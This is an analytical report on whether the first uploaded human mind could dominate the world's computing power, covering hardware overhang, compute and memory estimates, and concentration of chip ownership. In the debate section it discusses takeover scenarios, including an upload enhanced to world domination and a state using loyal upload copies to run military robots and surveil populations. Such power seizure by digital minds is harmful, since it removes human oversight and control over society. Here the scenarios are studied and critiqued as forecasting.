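# Could the first uploaded mind take most of the world's computing power? Winner-take-all outcomes and hardware overhang

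## What an upload is and what the first one could win

An upload is a working software model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Some writers call it a whole brain emulation, an "em" or a "bot". Nobody has made one. The idea belongs partly to computational neuroscience, which builds software models of nerve cells and circuits, and partly to a small literature in economics and futurism on what would happen if such models ever reached the scale of a whole brain.

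Most of that literature depends on the fact that software is easy to copy. If the first upload could do a paid job, its owner could run a second copy, and eventually a millionth, for little more than the cost of the computers. In *Racing toward the spike*, the writer Damien Broderick (2004) suggested that if uploads multiplied soon after the technology emerged, early adopters "would gobble up most of the available computing resources". Whether they would depends on how much suitable hardware exists by then, who holds it, and how soon a second project succeeds.

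### From brain to program

The fullest technical description of uploading is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the task into three capabilities, each corresponding to a technology.

In scanning, the first of three technologies, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image each piece finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less. Experts at an Oxford workshop in 2007 thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The second technology, neural modelling, turns the images into a program. Software traces each neuron through the images, finds its connections, identifies its cell type and fills in the numbers in the equations that describe how such a cell responds to its inputs. The third is computing. A machine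 with enough memory and speed runs all the equations together, along with a simulated body and surroundings for the model to perceive and act on. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) count the body and surroundings as a fourth technology.

In principle, none of this requires anyone to understand how a brain thinks. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares uploading to porting a program to a new type of computer. A programmer can port code without knowing what it does, as long as she knows the language it is written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses and cells. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same assumption, but add that some understanding of how the brain works will be necessary in practice, at least to know which data matter and to test the result.

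The bet can fail because it depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which a simplified description will do. Ordinary computers have this property, so a program can imitate an old games console by reproducing its logic and ignoring the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies keep changing the large-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence at every level of detail. The rest of this report would then be moot.

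Present brain models fall far short of an upload. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that no existing model of any animal's brain contains all the components an emulation needs, not even those of the worm and the fruit fly. The nearest thing to a human-scale attempt came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model could hardly have carried over the scanned man's skills or memories.

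The economic argument depends on an upload's skills and memories. Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements from a list of brain parts up to a full continuation of the original person. An "individual brain emulation" retains most of the memories and skills of the original brain, and a "social role-fit" emulation could hold down a normal human job. They treat whether the program has experiences as a separate question. An employer could pay for a program that drafts contracts as well as the lawyer it came from, whether or not it has experiences, though this leaves open how the program ought to be treated.

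### Speeds, copies and saved states

Processing capacity, or "compute", is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Nobody knows how much compute one upload would need, although this is the most important number in the subject. Hanson assumed 10^15 instructions per second. Twenty years later Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew the requirement at random in each of 100,000 simulated futures, because it depends on the unknown level of detail at which scale separation occurs. He judged uploads unlikely to be feasible only if the requirement exceeded 10^33 instructions per second, which is 10^18 times Hanson's figure.

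If we use Hanson's figure purely as an illustration, and count one instruction as one floating-point operation, a machine capable of 10^18 FLOP/s could run a thousand uploads at the speed of a living brain. It could instead run ten uploads a hundred times faster, since, as Sandberg notes, a faster emulation needs proportionally more computing power. How far the brain's work can be divided among processors running in parallel limits this speedup. An upload at a hundred times normal speed would get through a year of study in under four days.

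Copying matters more than speed. A copy begins with everything the original knew at that moment, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ. Human populations grow at the pace of pregnancy and schooling. Hanson points out that upload copies need neither before they can work, so an upload population could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and somebody could pay for it. All the running copies descended from one scanned person can be called a copy family.

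An upload's owner could also save its state and restore it later. Hanson saw this mainly as insurance against death. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an upload when it is rested and at its sharpest, then starting a fresh copy for each short task and deleting that copy when the task is done. No copy would get tired or bored, and Shulman thinks output might rise severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour or so. The method assumes that copies consent to deletion, and he uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members would accept it for the group's sake.

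A firm that wants a thousand human specialists has to train a thousand people, but with uploads it only has to train one, perhaps at high speed, and then copy it.

### Three prizes

"The first upload takes everything" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject switch between them. The first upload and its copies might do most of the work done by uploads. The owner of those uploads might hold most of the compute and wealth. Or one actor might gain lasting political control.

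Hanson's essay shows how a copy family could do most of the work without its owner, or anyone else in particular, getting most of the wealth. He imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for a copy of her, to be repaid out of the copy's wages. If the wages cover the loan and a tolerable living, she may agree, and keep agreeing until competition among the copies pushes the pay of contract lawyers down to the least that any such upload will accept. By then a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of her. Hanson thinks this could happen across the economy, with billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" filling almost every kind of job. The copies would be poor, and the gains would go to the lenders and their shareholders, who could be millions of ordinary people with savings in mutual funds.

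Great wealth need not bring political control. In late 2008 Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). In Hanson's scenario, the leading upload company earns many trillions of dollars more than its rivals but comes nowhere near taking over the world. The example is imperfect, because many trillions may be less than most of the world's wealth. But even a company that owned most of the compute would still operate on some government's territory and under its laws. Shulman, who joined the debate as a guest, thought it absurd to expect a state to leave such a firm alone. He expected officials to invoke national security and seize the technology once they knew what the firm had.

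The standard term for political control is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic with a great variety of people and aims would qualify. Bostrom's examples include an upload that is enhanced until it is superintelligent and then achieves world domination.

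Shulman described a more mundane route during the 2008 debate. In it, a country with a large share of the world's computers runs a secret crash programme and scans only people of proven loyalty. It tests the resulting uploads exhaustively, then has copies run its military robots and watch its population. Other copies do research very fast until the state can extend its control to the rest of the world. Hanson replied that this sounded like Dr. Strangelove, and asked whether any social scientist found it remotely plausible. The economist James Miller, another guest, said yes. Both sides had only historical analogy as evidence, and it is hard to see what better evidence there could have been.

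A singleton could also form without a single winner. In his 2010 paper, Shulman describes rival states, each staffed by copies of a different person, that agree to a treaty and police it with joint teams of inspectors. Enough such agreements would together form a singleton.

### The argument in steps

The case for a first-takes-all outcome developed over about two decades. Hanson published his essay in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. The Oxford roadmap and the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, to which Shulman contributed, date from 2008. Shulman's paper on superorganisms followed in 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), presented at a philosophy conference in Munich that October, argued that the later the software for machine intelligence arrives, the more spare hardware will be available to run it. Sandberg's 2014 model gave rough probabilities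 for when uploads might arrive and which technology would delay them. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) described an upload society in detail.

Pieced together from these writings, the argument has five premises:

1. When the first upload works, the world already has hardware that could run a great many uploads.
2. Copies of the first upload, or their owner, can obtain much of that hardware quickly.
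3. Rival projects produce their own uploads too late to claim a large share of it.
4. The copies, or the owner who controls them, act as a single party.
5. Control of compute converts into wealth or power.

If all five premises hold, the first upload or its owner ends up far ahead of everyone else. The later sections test them against numbers and critics' objections.

The premise about existing hardware has the simplest logic. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post on the Munich talk, contrasts two ways machine intelligence could arrive. If hardware is the obstacle, the first success comes on the largest computer anyone can afford, leaving little capacity for a second copy. If insight is the obstacle, computers keep improving while researchers are stuck, so there is room for many copies when the breakthrough comes. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang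 and adds that it applies to brain emulations too, if neuroscience turns out to be the obstacle. Hanson described the same effect in 1994, arguing that delay would widen the early uploads' advantage because computers would keep getting cheaper.

In the debate, Shulman lists several ways to obtain the hardware. A government could hand over the nation's server farms. A private project could sell music, games and books made by sped-up uploads and spend the proceeds on computing. It could also secretly bargain with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their machines.

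Hanson's main reply was that he could not see how the leading project would be "much more than a year ahead" of its rivals, given how much money would pour in once news of a success got out. He also doubted that copies would act together, and asked if Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Shulman answered that copies could keep their shared aims by returning regularly to an earlier saved state.

The three prizes depend on different premises. One copy family could do most of the upload work without its copies cooperating; Hanson's contract lawyers compete with one another and still fill the profession. Even rivals that appear quickly might not prevent this, since employers may prefer workers with a longer record, and Hanson expects early uploads to have more experience than latecomers. For an owner to hold most of the wealth, lenders, courts and the copies themselves must also respect the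 owner's claim on what the copies earn. Lasting political control requires either all of that or the backing of a state, and other states must also fail to respond in time.

The premises also depend on one another. A lead of a few months might be enough if there is a large stock of idle or purchasable hardware, but without that stock a copy family could grow only as fast as factories made new machines, and even a year's lead might matter little.

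## What hardware overhang is and how much hardware could run uploads

Of the five premises, the one about existing hardware is the easiest to check against current data. Analysts now count the world's AI chips every quarter, so we know roughly how many exist. But the number a single upload would need is far less certain, with serious estimates ranging from half a chip to more chips than have ever been made.

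### Overhang, falling prices and better software

The usual definition comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. An overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody finishes the software for one. If the owners then use that hardware to run the new software, the number of such systems goes from zero to many almost at once. In the opposite case, the software is ready while the hardware is still expensive, so the first system costs a great deal and such systems stay rare.

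The overhang ratio for uploads is H/c, where H is the total compute of existing hardware that could run uploads and c is the compute needed to run one upload at the speed of a living brain. This ratio is the number of uploads that existing hardware could run on the day the first one works. If it is close to one, the first upload uses all the suitable hardware, and a second copy can't run until more is built. If it is a million, there is already enough hardware for a great many more copies, and running them requires only permission and money.

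Falling hardware prices make each upload cheaper to run, but they don't by themselves create an overhang. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. However steeply prices have been falling, if hardware held the first upload back, H/c is small on the day it works.

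Room to improve the software is also different from hardware overhang. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from a venture capital firm, reports that in February 2026 an AMD chip running a particular language model produced 192 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. By May, the same chip and model produced 3,660, because programmers had made three changes to a piece of free software. If the first upload's code is as inefficient as that, its owner could later run nineteen copies on the same hardware that first ran one. In the ratio, H stays the same and c falls. Lowering c takes skilled work after the first day, whereas an overhang exists on the first day even if nobody improves the code.

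### How much compute one upload needs

The Oxford roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom contains the best-known estimates of c, one for each level of detail in a brain model. A coarse model that groups neurons into populations would need about 10^15 FLOP/s. A spiking network, which treats each neuron as a simple unit that either fires or stays quiet, would need about 10^18. An electrophysiological model, which divides each neuron into many small compartments and tracks the electrical activity in each, would need about 10^22. Adding the cell's metabolism raises this to 10^25. A model that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43, which no conceivable stock of chips could provide.

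The spiking figure can be reconstructed from the number of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A human brain has 10^15 of them by a generous count, and a program that updates each one a thousand times a second performs about 10^18 operations a second. The electrophysiological figure is ten thousand times larger because the model has more parts, tracks several quantities in each and needs shorter time steps.

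Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop on how detailed an emulation would need to be. Most answers fell between the spiking network and the metabolic model, which differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require. A few people thought less detail would be enough, and a few thought more would be needed.

Joe Carlsmith (2020) reached lower numbers in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of his approaches, the mechanistic method, starts from the brain's signalling. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations for the effect of each signal and arrives at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

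Part of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the roadmap's comes from how they count operations. The calculation that gives 10^18 updates every synapse every millisecond, even if nothing has happened there. Carlsmith counts work only when a signal arrives, which lowers the count by a factor of a thousand or more because most synapses are quiet at any given moment. A programmer might be able to save the same work in a real emulation, at least if a resting synapse does nothing that matters.

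Carlsmith was also estimating something different, which is how much compute would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. A program could do that without reproducing anybody's memories or temperament, but an upload also has to be a particular person. Anything that emulates a brain can do what the brain does, so the minimum compute for those tasks cannot be more than c. If Carlsmith's range is right, it is therefore a floor for uploads. Nothing in his method supports treating the middle of the range, 10^15, as the compute an upload needs, though many discussions of digital minds use a number of that size.

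Most of the disagreement is about biology, and it remains unresolved. Several speakers at a 2023 meeting in Oxfordshire, reported in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), gave reasons to fear that c may be high. Barry Bentley described recordings from the worm *C. elegans* in which only about 1 per cent of the pairs of neurons with correlated activity had a synapse between them. If chemical signals that bypass synapses explain much of the other correlations, a model built from a wiring diagram leaves out much of what the worm's nervous system does. Renaud Jolivet complained that emulation research ignores glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, and that nobody has good computational models of them. But Michael Andregg, who builds computing hardware, thought emulation might be easier than people assume, especially if a circuit-level simulation is enough.

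Correlated firing between two neurons with no synapse between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third neuron can drive both. Still, it would be odd to treat the simplest level as the default when no one has yet convincingly emulated the worm, which has about 300 neurons.

The latest survey of the field does not narrow the range much. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), which summarizes a technical report by Schons and colleagues, lists as an open question which brain structures are essential and which are merely nice to have. It says researchers must answer this before they scale up to mammals, and suggests first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. Until someone does this or something similar, any estimate of c should carry an uncertainty of many powers of ten.

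### Dividing the world's chips by one upload

The supply is much easier to estimate. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI work in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second on paper. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100 can perform 1,979 trillion per second, or roughly 2 × 10^15.

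Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and implies about 12 million by the middle of that year. Li calculated for Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the total grew 2.6-fold over the twelve months from mid-2025. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI did not publish this figure, which is subject to the errors in both estimates, but even a factor-of-two error would be small compared with the uncertainty about c.

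If the first human upload had started working in mid-2026, and speed were the only constraint, the world's AI chips could have run about 60 million uploads at a c of 10^15, 60,000 at 10^18, or six at 10^22. At 10^25, all those chips together could not have run a single upload at even a hundredth of normal speed.

Even the figure of six is doubtful, because it depends on chips in Tennessee, Indiana and Inner Mongolia working together on one brain. The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI reports that its owner, SpaceX, is aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents there. That comes to just under 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An upload that needed 10^22 FLOP/s to match the speed of a living brain would run there at a little over a quarter of that speed.

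That limit may not last. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, a site able to run such an upload at full speed would come little more than a year after Colossus 2's planned expansion. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and c stayed the same, each year's delay in producing the first upload would multiply the overhang ratio by 2.6.

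### Why speed on paper overstates the number of uploads

All these ratios use 8-bit arithmetic, in which a number can take only 256 different values. This suits modern AI models, but neuroscientists usually simulate nerve cells with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can pile up over millions of time steps. Epoch AI notes that a chip's peak speed usually falls in proportion as the numbers get longer. Switching to 32 bits would therefore cut every ratio above to a quarter or less, which is a small correction compared with the problem of memory.

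A brain model has to store the state of all its synapses, and to run fast it has to keep most of that data close to the processors. The roadmap puts the memory needed at very roughly 100 terabytes for a population model and about 10,000 terabytes for a spiking or electrophysiological model, or around ten bytes for each of 10^15 synapses. About 500 H100s would be fast enough to run a spiking upload, but holding it in their memory would take 125,000, because a standard H100 has 80 gigabytes.

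The table shows this calculation for the mid-2026 stock, assuming each H100-equivalent has as much memory as an H100. Every entry is illustrative and depends on the guesses in the roadmap.

| Level of detail | c (FLOP/s) | Memory per upload (terabytes) | Uploads by speed alone | Uploads by chip memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 10^15 | 100 | 60 million | 25,000 |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 250 |
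| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10,000 | 6 | 250 |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | none | 2 |

The smaller of the last two numbers in each row is the number of uploads the hardware could run. For the coarsest model, limited memory reduces that number from the population of a large country to that of a small town. For the spiking network, it reduces the number from the workforce of a large company to the enrollment of a village school. Processing speed is the tighter limit only for the more detailed models.

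There are ways to ease this memory limit. Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100, has 76 per cent more memory. Engineers could also store each synapse in fewer bytes, or keep seldom-used ones in the cheaper, slower memory of ordinary servers. With 10^14 synapses at one byte each, a spiking upload would shrink to 100 terabytes, and existing chips could hold 25,000 of them. I therefore wouldn't rely on the exact figures in the table. But the first upload's developers will probably focus on getting it to work at all, and software written that way tends to use more memory than it needs.

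With slower memory, the next constraint is bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its processors. Epoch AI puts the combined memory bandwidth of all the AI chips shipped in its data at 68 to 75 million terabytes per second. A spiking upload that reads each synapse only when a signal arrives, about once a second on average, would move 10,000 terabytes per second, so these chips have enough bandwidth for about 7,000 such uploads. An upload that goes through all its synapses every millisecond, as in the calculation behind the 10^18 figure, would move a thousand times as much data, so the chips would have enough bandwidth for only about seven. Programmers could avoid some of that traffic by doing more work on each piece of data while it is on the chip, but how much depends on the same unsettled biological details.

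Chips also have to exchange data. At the Foresight workshop, Andregg divided an emulation's needs into processors, memory and the links between them, and said people who estimate the compute often overlook communication. He put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars for each gigabit per second. If each of 86 billion neurons fires once a second, and every signal has to reach 100 other chips as a 64-bit message, the network must carry about 550,000 gigabits a second, and the equipment for a single upload would cost roughly $5.5 million. If each signal has to reach 1,000 chips, the cost rises to $55 million. Placing closely connected neurons on the same chip would reduce the cost.

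Experience with AI models suggests that the links between chips matter a great deal in practice. Jung (2025), in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, argues that communication between chips often takes up most of the running time of large AI workloads. His employer, Panmnesia, has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others have also measured large effects. Wing cites tests by the analysts SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia chip ran the same model 4.4 times faster in a rack of 72 tightly linked chips than in an ordinary server with eight. Epoch AI estimates that the two Nvidia chip types used in such racks made up about 40 per cent of the world's supply, measured by speed, by the end of 2025.

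Epoch AI has started to include these constraints in its accounts. Li, who estimated the 2.6-fold growth in speed, also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the second figure accounts for memory size, bandwidth and the links between chips. On this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight H200s, a far bigger advantage than its arithmetic speed suggests. However, when Epoch AI checked the method against a real model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Estimates of a year's progress in hardware can therefore differ by a factor of nearly two depending on the job. Nobody has a comparable index for brain emulation, which uses scattered memory reads and tiny messages in a pattern quite unlike a language model's.

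The Fudan University simulation comes closest to a direct test. If its speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, running it in real time would take 120 times its 14,000 processors, or about 1.7 million. Those processors were probably much weaker than H100s, and the team was not trying to minimize the hardware an upload would need. Even so, 1.7 million is far more than the 500 H100s that the spiking estimate implies.

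### Desktop computers and data centres

Epoch AI tracks only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, so these figures exclude the processors in the world's laptops, phones and games consoles. A copy family of uploads the size the roadmap describes could not spread from one home computer to the next. It is natural to picture this because the early writing on uploads dates from a time when much of the world's computing sat on desks.

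A home computer might have 16 gigabytes of memory, so holding a spiking upload of 10,000 terabytes would take 625,000 of them linked together. If they had to exchange the 550,000 gigabits a second of the earlier example, each would need to send almost a gigabit a second continuously, far more than most home connections can manage. Even the coarse population model would fill the memory of more than 6,000 home computers.

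Distance adds an unavoidable delay to communication between computers. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and a message across the public internet often takes tens of milliseconds. Neighbouring neurons affect each other within a few milliseconds, so an upload scattered over a continent would have to run slower than a living brain to keep its parts in step. If an upload ran at a hundred times normal speed, a millisecond of its time would be ten microseconds of ours, in which light in fibre travels two kilometres. Such an upload would have to run on one campus, and preferably in one building.

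Ordinary computers therefore add to H only if a whole upload fits on one machine, or on a few machines in the same room. The overhang would then be enormous, and billions of people would own part of it. At any level of detail in the roadmap's main range, however, only large data centres have hardware that could run an upload, and few people control them.

### Chips that exist and chips an upload could get

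The AI Impacts entry on hardware overhang first describes hardware that "can be diverted" to the new software. In its fuller definition, the hardware only has to exist, and its diversion is an "if". For the first upload's owner, getting the hardware diverted is most of the problem.

Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes months. The running chips are busy. Epoch AI describes supply in 2026 as tight and reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent that year. A newcomer who wanted a million chips would have to outbid companies that badly want them.

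Even if plenty of hardware is available to rent, running an upload on it is profitable only if the upload's work is worth more than the rent. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 (an older site) and part of Colossus 2, or no more than $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. At c = 10^18, an upload would need 500 chips on speed alone, costing up to $25 million a year, and very few people do work worth that much. At c = 10^15, it would need half a chip, costing up to $25,000 a year, and the owner could profitably copy almost any skilled worker.

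An owner that already has the chips would face quite different difficulties. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If Google had produced a spiking upload at that point, its chips would have been fast enough for 10,000 copies but would have had enough memory for only about 40. Google could have run them without anyone's permission, but it would have had to take the chips away from search, advertising and its cloud customers.

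Most other candidates would have to rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* stresses that a chip's owner is not always its user, and that OpenAI and Anthropic run almost entirely on chips belonging to cloud companies. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, between 10 and 15 per cent of those in operation. The five best-supplied AI developers together probably used less than half of the total. Many of the chips were therefore doing other work, such as choosing what appears in social media feeds, and their owners could in principle have switched them to uploads for a high enough price.

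The stock is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or anything they rent abroad. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If the US government seized the server farms on its own territory for a crash programme of the kind Shulman described, it would get most of the world's upload-capable hardware, far more than any other government could get the same way.

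## Which technology arrives last

Companies buy AI chips whether or not anyone is close to copying a brain, so the number of uploads those chips could run on the first day depends on what delayed the first upload. Shulman and Sandberg made this argument about AI in general in 2010, while criticizing a popular forecast.

Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge made versions of the forecast that computers would keep improving until it was cheap to buy more processing power than a human brain has. Somebody would then probably write human-level AI software within two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

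It is doubtful that cheap hardware leads readily to finished software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. He suspected that AI depended on rare insights, many of which had to wait for earlier experiments. Extra staff don't speed that up much, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

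A hardware overhang builds up only while software is the obstacle. Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect uploads to arrive early and growth to be gradual afterwards, while a pessimist should expect them to arrive late and very suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that they would arrive both late and smoothly.

The evidence from AI is out of date, since much of the progress after 2010 came from training larger models on more hardware. Sandberg extended the argument to uploads, which it fits better because building a faster computer doesn't reveal which receptors are at a synapse.

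### A first upload on rented computers

When hardware comes last, the project has no computing power to spare, but the rest of the world may own far more than the project does. In James Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots", for example, the first upload runs at great expense on rented cloud computers. Miller wrote the piece in November 2008 as a guest post in the debate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later published as a book.

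A project with a billion dollars could rent 20,000 H100-equivalents for a year at $50,000 each, the most that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2026. If one upload needed all 20,000, the world's mid-2026 stock of about 31 million could have run some 1,500 uploads. If the project spent the same billion in a single month, it could rent 240,000 chips and run an upload twelve times as demanding. The world's stock could have run only about 130 uploads of that size. Renting makes the first upload possible sooner, and so reduces the overhang when it arrives.

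The first upload would also be a bad investment if it cost a billion dollars a year to run, because nobody would lend money for a second copy of such an expensive worker. If the price of computing keeps falling at the recent rate for AI chips, and nobody improves the software, that cost would take about 17 years to fall to a million dollars a year. Meanwhile, the owner would have a famous demonstration but no viable business, and everyone else would have time to react.

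### A hundred thousand simulated futures

In his 2014 model, Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each technology is to arrive last. The model assumes that an upload arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough and some project can afford the computer.

Each of the 100,000 runs draws its own values for these inputs. The level of detail required varies around the electrophysiological level, which the experts at the Oxford workshop leaned towards. The project's budget is between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely. Computing power follows an S-shaped curve, because physical limits must eventually slow its growth, and Sandberg fitted the curve to a new random sample of historical data for each run. Serious work on scanning whole brains begins within thirty years of 2014 and succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten. Work on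 interpreting the scans begins on the same date, but the time it takes to succeed has a spread of thirty years, because he considered it the hardest part to estimate.

He ran the model with performance data from Koh and Magee, and again with an older set from the economist William Nordhaus.

| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
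| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Median arrival, if uploads ever arrive | 2064 | 2059 |
| Runs in which computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |

The two columns mostly agree about hardware, although their shares differ. With the Nordhaus data, computers never become good enough in 51 per cent of runs, yet only 32 per cent count as limited by computing, so the shares must cover only runs in which an upload eventually arrives. If the same is true of the other column, computing is the obstacle in about two-thirds of all runs with either dataset, once the failed runs are included. The shares differ because brains that are very hard to compute tend to be uploaded late with one dataset and never with the other.

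Sandberg also tried a plain exponential curve in place of the S-shaped one. It followed the long-run trend in computing but missed the faster growth after 2000, so the median arrival moved to 2115 and computing generally came last, with mild overhangs. Slow progress in hardware is therefore enough to produce a late and smooth arrival, a combination he had found hard to defend four years earlier.

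Sandberg measures spare capacity by "overshoot", the number of uploads that a million dollars could run when the first one works. He thought uploads would begin to compete with human workers at about a million dollars each. When computing comes last, overshoot lies between 0.001 and 1 by construction, because the project has just spent its whole budget of a million to a billion dollars on one upload. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, overshoot has no such ceiling. The most typical half of the runs stayed below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. At 10^16, a million dollars would run more than a million uploads for every person now alive. Such runs combine a surprisingly simple brain with a very late discovery, and Sandberg did not know how seriously to take them.

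The percentages are also unreliable. He describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses", and the model dates from 2014, before the boom in AI chips. He capped the budget at $1 billion, which makes computing come last too often; Anthropic's 2026 chip agreement runs to as much as $15 billion a year. He also assumed that computers would have enough memory for an upload many years before they had enough speed, but for the simpler brain models the reverse now looks true. The model omits energy costs, even though in some runs a single upload would use more electricity than the whole world generated at the time.

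### Computing and scanning in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to the present. It covers the worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human, and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

The computing estimates cover two models, one with very simple neurons and another that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. A modern graphics processor could simulate the brain of the worm or the fly, and a human brain would need a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus. These estimates assume theoretical peak speeds, which real simulations don't reach. When a Japanese team simulated a human-scale cerebellum of 68 billion neurons on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer, the simulation ran 578 times slower than a living cerebellum.

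Both models also leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. Shulman's method of restarting a fresh copy for each short task would hide some of the damage, but an uploaded lawyer would still have to remember page one of a contract when reading page forty.

Memory chips are a bigger worry than processors. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004 with 10 terabytes of memory, to El Capitan, its counterpart twenty years later. El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory. By the Oxford roadmap's estimate, it could hold about half of one spiking upload. But a company could buy a large enough machine today to run a single upload at this level of detail. Computing would be the last technology to arrive only if an upload needed much more detail.

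Scanning is further behind. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but when the data came out in 2024, people had checked and corrected only 104 of them, at more than three and a half hours each. At that pace, checking all 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. Imaging alone would take 30,000 electron microscopes a decade.

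The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, so the price has to fall at least another hundredfold before even a rich government would consider funding it. AI tools have cut the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Another promising method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve its synapses. One such microscope, costing $175,000 to $250,000, can image a whole mouse brain in a day, although far too coarsely to trace the wiring.

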